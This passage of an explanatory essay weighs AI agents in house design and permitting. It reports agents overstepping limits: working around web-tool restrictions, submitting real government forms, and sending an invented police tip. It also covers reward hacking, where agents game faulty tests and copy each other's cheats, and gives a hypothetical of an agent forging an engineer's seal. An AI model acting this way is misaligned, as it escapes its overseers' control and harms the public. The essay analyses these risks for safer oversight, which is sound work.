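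Wrong advice can also mislead experts who look carefully. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time, and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for the inexperienced group and 45 per cent for the very experienced.

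These figures probably overstate the danger for structural work, because reading a scan takes judgement, while an engineer can recalculate a beam and get a definite answer. The figures may be a better guide to how an architect would judge a layout or a waterproofing detail. The difference between the two groups also suggests that firms would lose some protection if fewer juniors became experienced reviewers.

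The two arguments fit together. Suppose an agent makes fewer dangerous errors than a firm's staff, but lets one architect seal ten times as many houses and spend much less time on each.

| | Staff draw, architect reviews closely | Agent draws, architect skims |
|---|---|---|
| Houses sealed per year | 10 | 100 |
| Sets with a dangerous error before review | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those errors that the architect catches | 80% | 30% |
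| Houses that leave the office with one | 1% | 1.4% |
| Expected number per year | 0.1 | 1.4 |

A house in the second column is more likely to have a dangerous error after review, even though the agent makes less than half as many errors. If the architect reviewed the agent's drawings closely and still caught 80 per cent of the errors, only 0.4 per cent of houses would be left with a dangerous one, fewer than half as many as before.

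A signature is therefore worth having only if the reviewer has enough time to check the plans. Licensing boards could require a record of what the reviewer checked independently. For the beam, the reviewer could calculate a size from the span and loads before looking at the agent's answer. This takes a few minutes and keeps the agent's number from influencing the reviewer's.

### Agents that file forms and use websites

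An agent with a browser can act directly, while a wrong drawing has no effect until someone builds from it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

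These incidents resemble the routine work of getting a permit. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee and sent an invented tip to a police department. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form. The department processed none of them.

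These cases show that an agent can submit a false application to a government without being asked to. Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't disclose how many incidents it found or how many runs it reviewed, so the cases don't indicate how often an agent would do such things in an architect's office.

Suppose a city's website rejects the example house because the structural sheet has no engineer's seal. An agent should stop and tell the architect. But if the project folder contains a scanned seal from another job, the agent could paste it onto the sheet and resubmit the plans. The website would accept the application, and the city would have a forged document certifying a beam that no engineer had seen.

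Telling an agent not to sign or submit an application offers weak protection, because the agent might find another way to complete the task. It is safer to keep seals and signing passwords where the agent can't reach them, and to give it an account that can save an application but not submit it. A person then reads the application, pays the fee and submits it. Practice runs should use a copy of the form with no connection to the city. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works.

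The White House responded by telling AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi and colleagues note that the statement specified no penalties. The statement is addressed to AI companies, so an architecture firm would have to agree with the city on its own procedure for withdrawing a false filing.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A firm might divide the example house among several agents, one for the layout, one for the structure and one for the permit forms, and might also let them read work from other projects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how a bad shortcut could spread through such a team.

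Each agent in the experiments had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. The figures below come from several experiments.

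| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had examined it and, in nearly every case, rejected it | 34% |
| A new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record | 32% |
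| A new problem for a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% |

The third row is the most worrying for a firm that relies on checkers, because catching bad work isn't enough if other agents can still read it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

In the example house, suppose a software fault makes the beam-checking program reject every span over 3 metres. An honest agent reports the fault. A dishonest one enters the span as 1.8 metres, gets a pass and saves the result in a shared folder. Agents on other projects might copy the method, and some of their beams might really be too small.

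Vaid's results suggest that the firm could reduce the risk of cheating by removing rejected work from the shared record, starting a new agent for each house, and not telling agents that passing the check is enough. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing any teammate's work when told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20 per cent copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent for an accepted one.

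The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour in networks of 256 agents, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated when those networks moved on to a second problem.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Nobody has shown that design agents would copy a false span at similar rates. But they also work to pass automated checks and read shared files, so a firm should test whether they copy each other's cheats before it lets them see each other's work.

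### Loosening supervision in stages

Reviewing all of an agent's work indefinitely would waste much of its benefit, but trusting it from the start would be reckless. Utah is trying a middle course in medicine, where the state has allowed Nolla Health, a private company, to let an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three-stage plan. The last column below gives a possible equivalent for small houses.

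| Utah's stage | Doctors' review | Possible equivalent for houses |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | An architect and an engineer approve every set, and the engineer sizes the structure without seeing the agent's figures |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The agent issues the set, and an engineer reviews it before the builder orders materials |
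| After that | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | An architect samples most sheets, but an engineer still checks every beam and foundation |

The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with doctors 95 per cent of the time, causes no serious harm, and has the state's written approval. Utah used a similar approach in an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions. Doctors in that pilot review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

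Weeks or months usually pass between drawing a beam and installing it, so a later review can still happen before any harm occurs. With prescriptions, a patient may use a cream before a doctor reviews the case.

Utah's conditions for moving on would not work for houses, though. A bad reaction to an acne cream often appears within weeks, but an undersized beam might hold for several winters. After 12 weeks the house might not have a roof, so a record of no serious harm would be almost no evidence that the design was safe. A building pilot would instead have to count dangerous errors on the drawings by recalculating every structure, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers find them.

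It would also need more cases. If one house in 200 had a dangerous beam, the first 100 houses would contain none 61 per cent of the time:

0.995¹⁰⁰ = 61%

For 500 houses, the figure is 8 per cent. A city that permits 300 new houses a year would need 20 months to reach 500, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. Each new model would have to repeat at least the structural tests before it was given the old one's privileges.

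Agreement of 95 per cent is also too low a threshold when the failure of one part can bring down a roof. In a house with 40 structural members, it would allow two disagreements. The pilot could accept that rate for cupboard positions, but any beam that failed an engineer's calculation should return the agent to full review.

Utah's rules on liability are a better model. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also states that the permission is not an endorsement by the state. A similar rule for buildings would let the family claim against the company even if no architect had sealed the drawings. But the Utah agreement runs for only 12 months, and an AI company could close long before a beam fails.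 A city would therefore need to make the company buy insurance in advance to cover each house for at least ten years.
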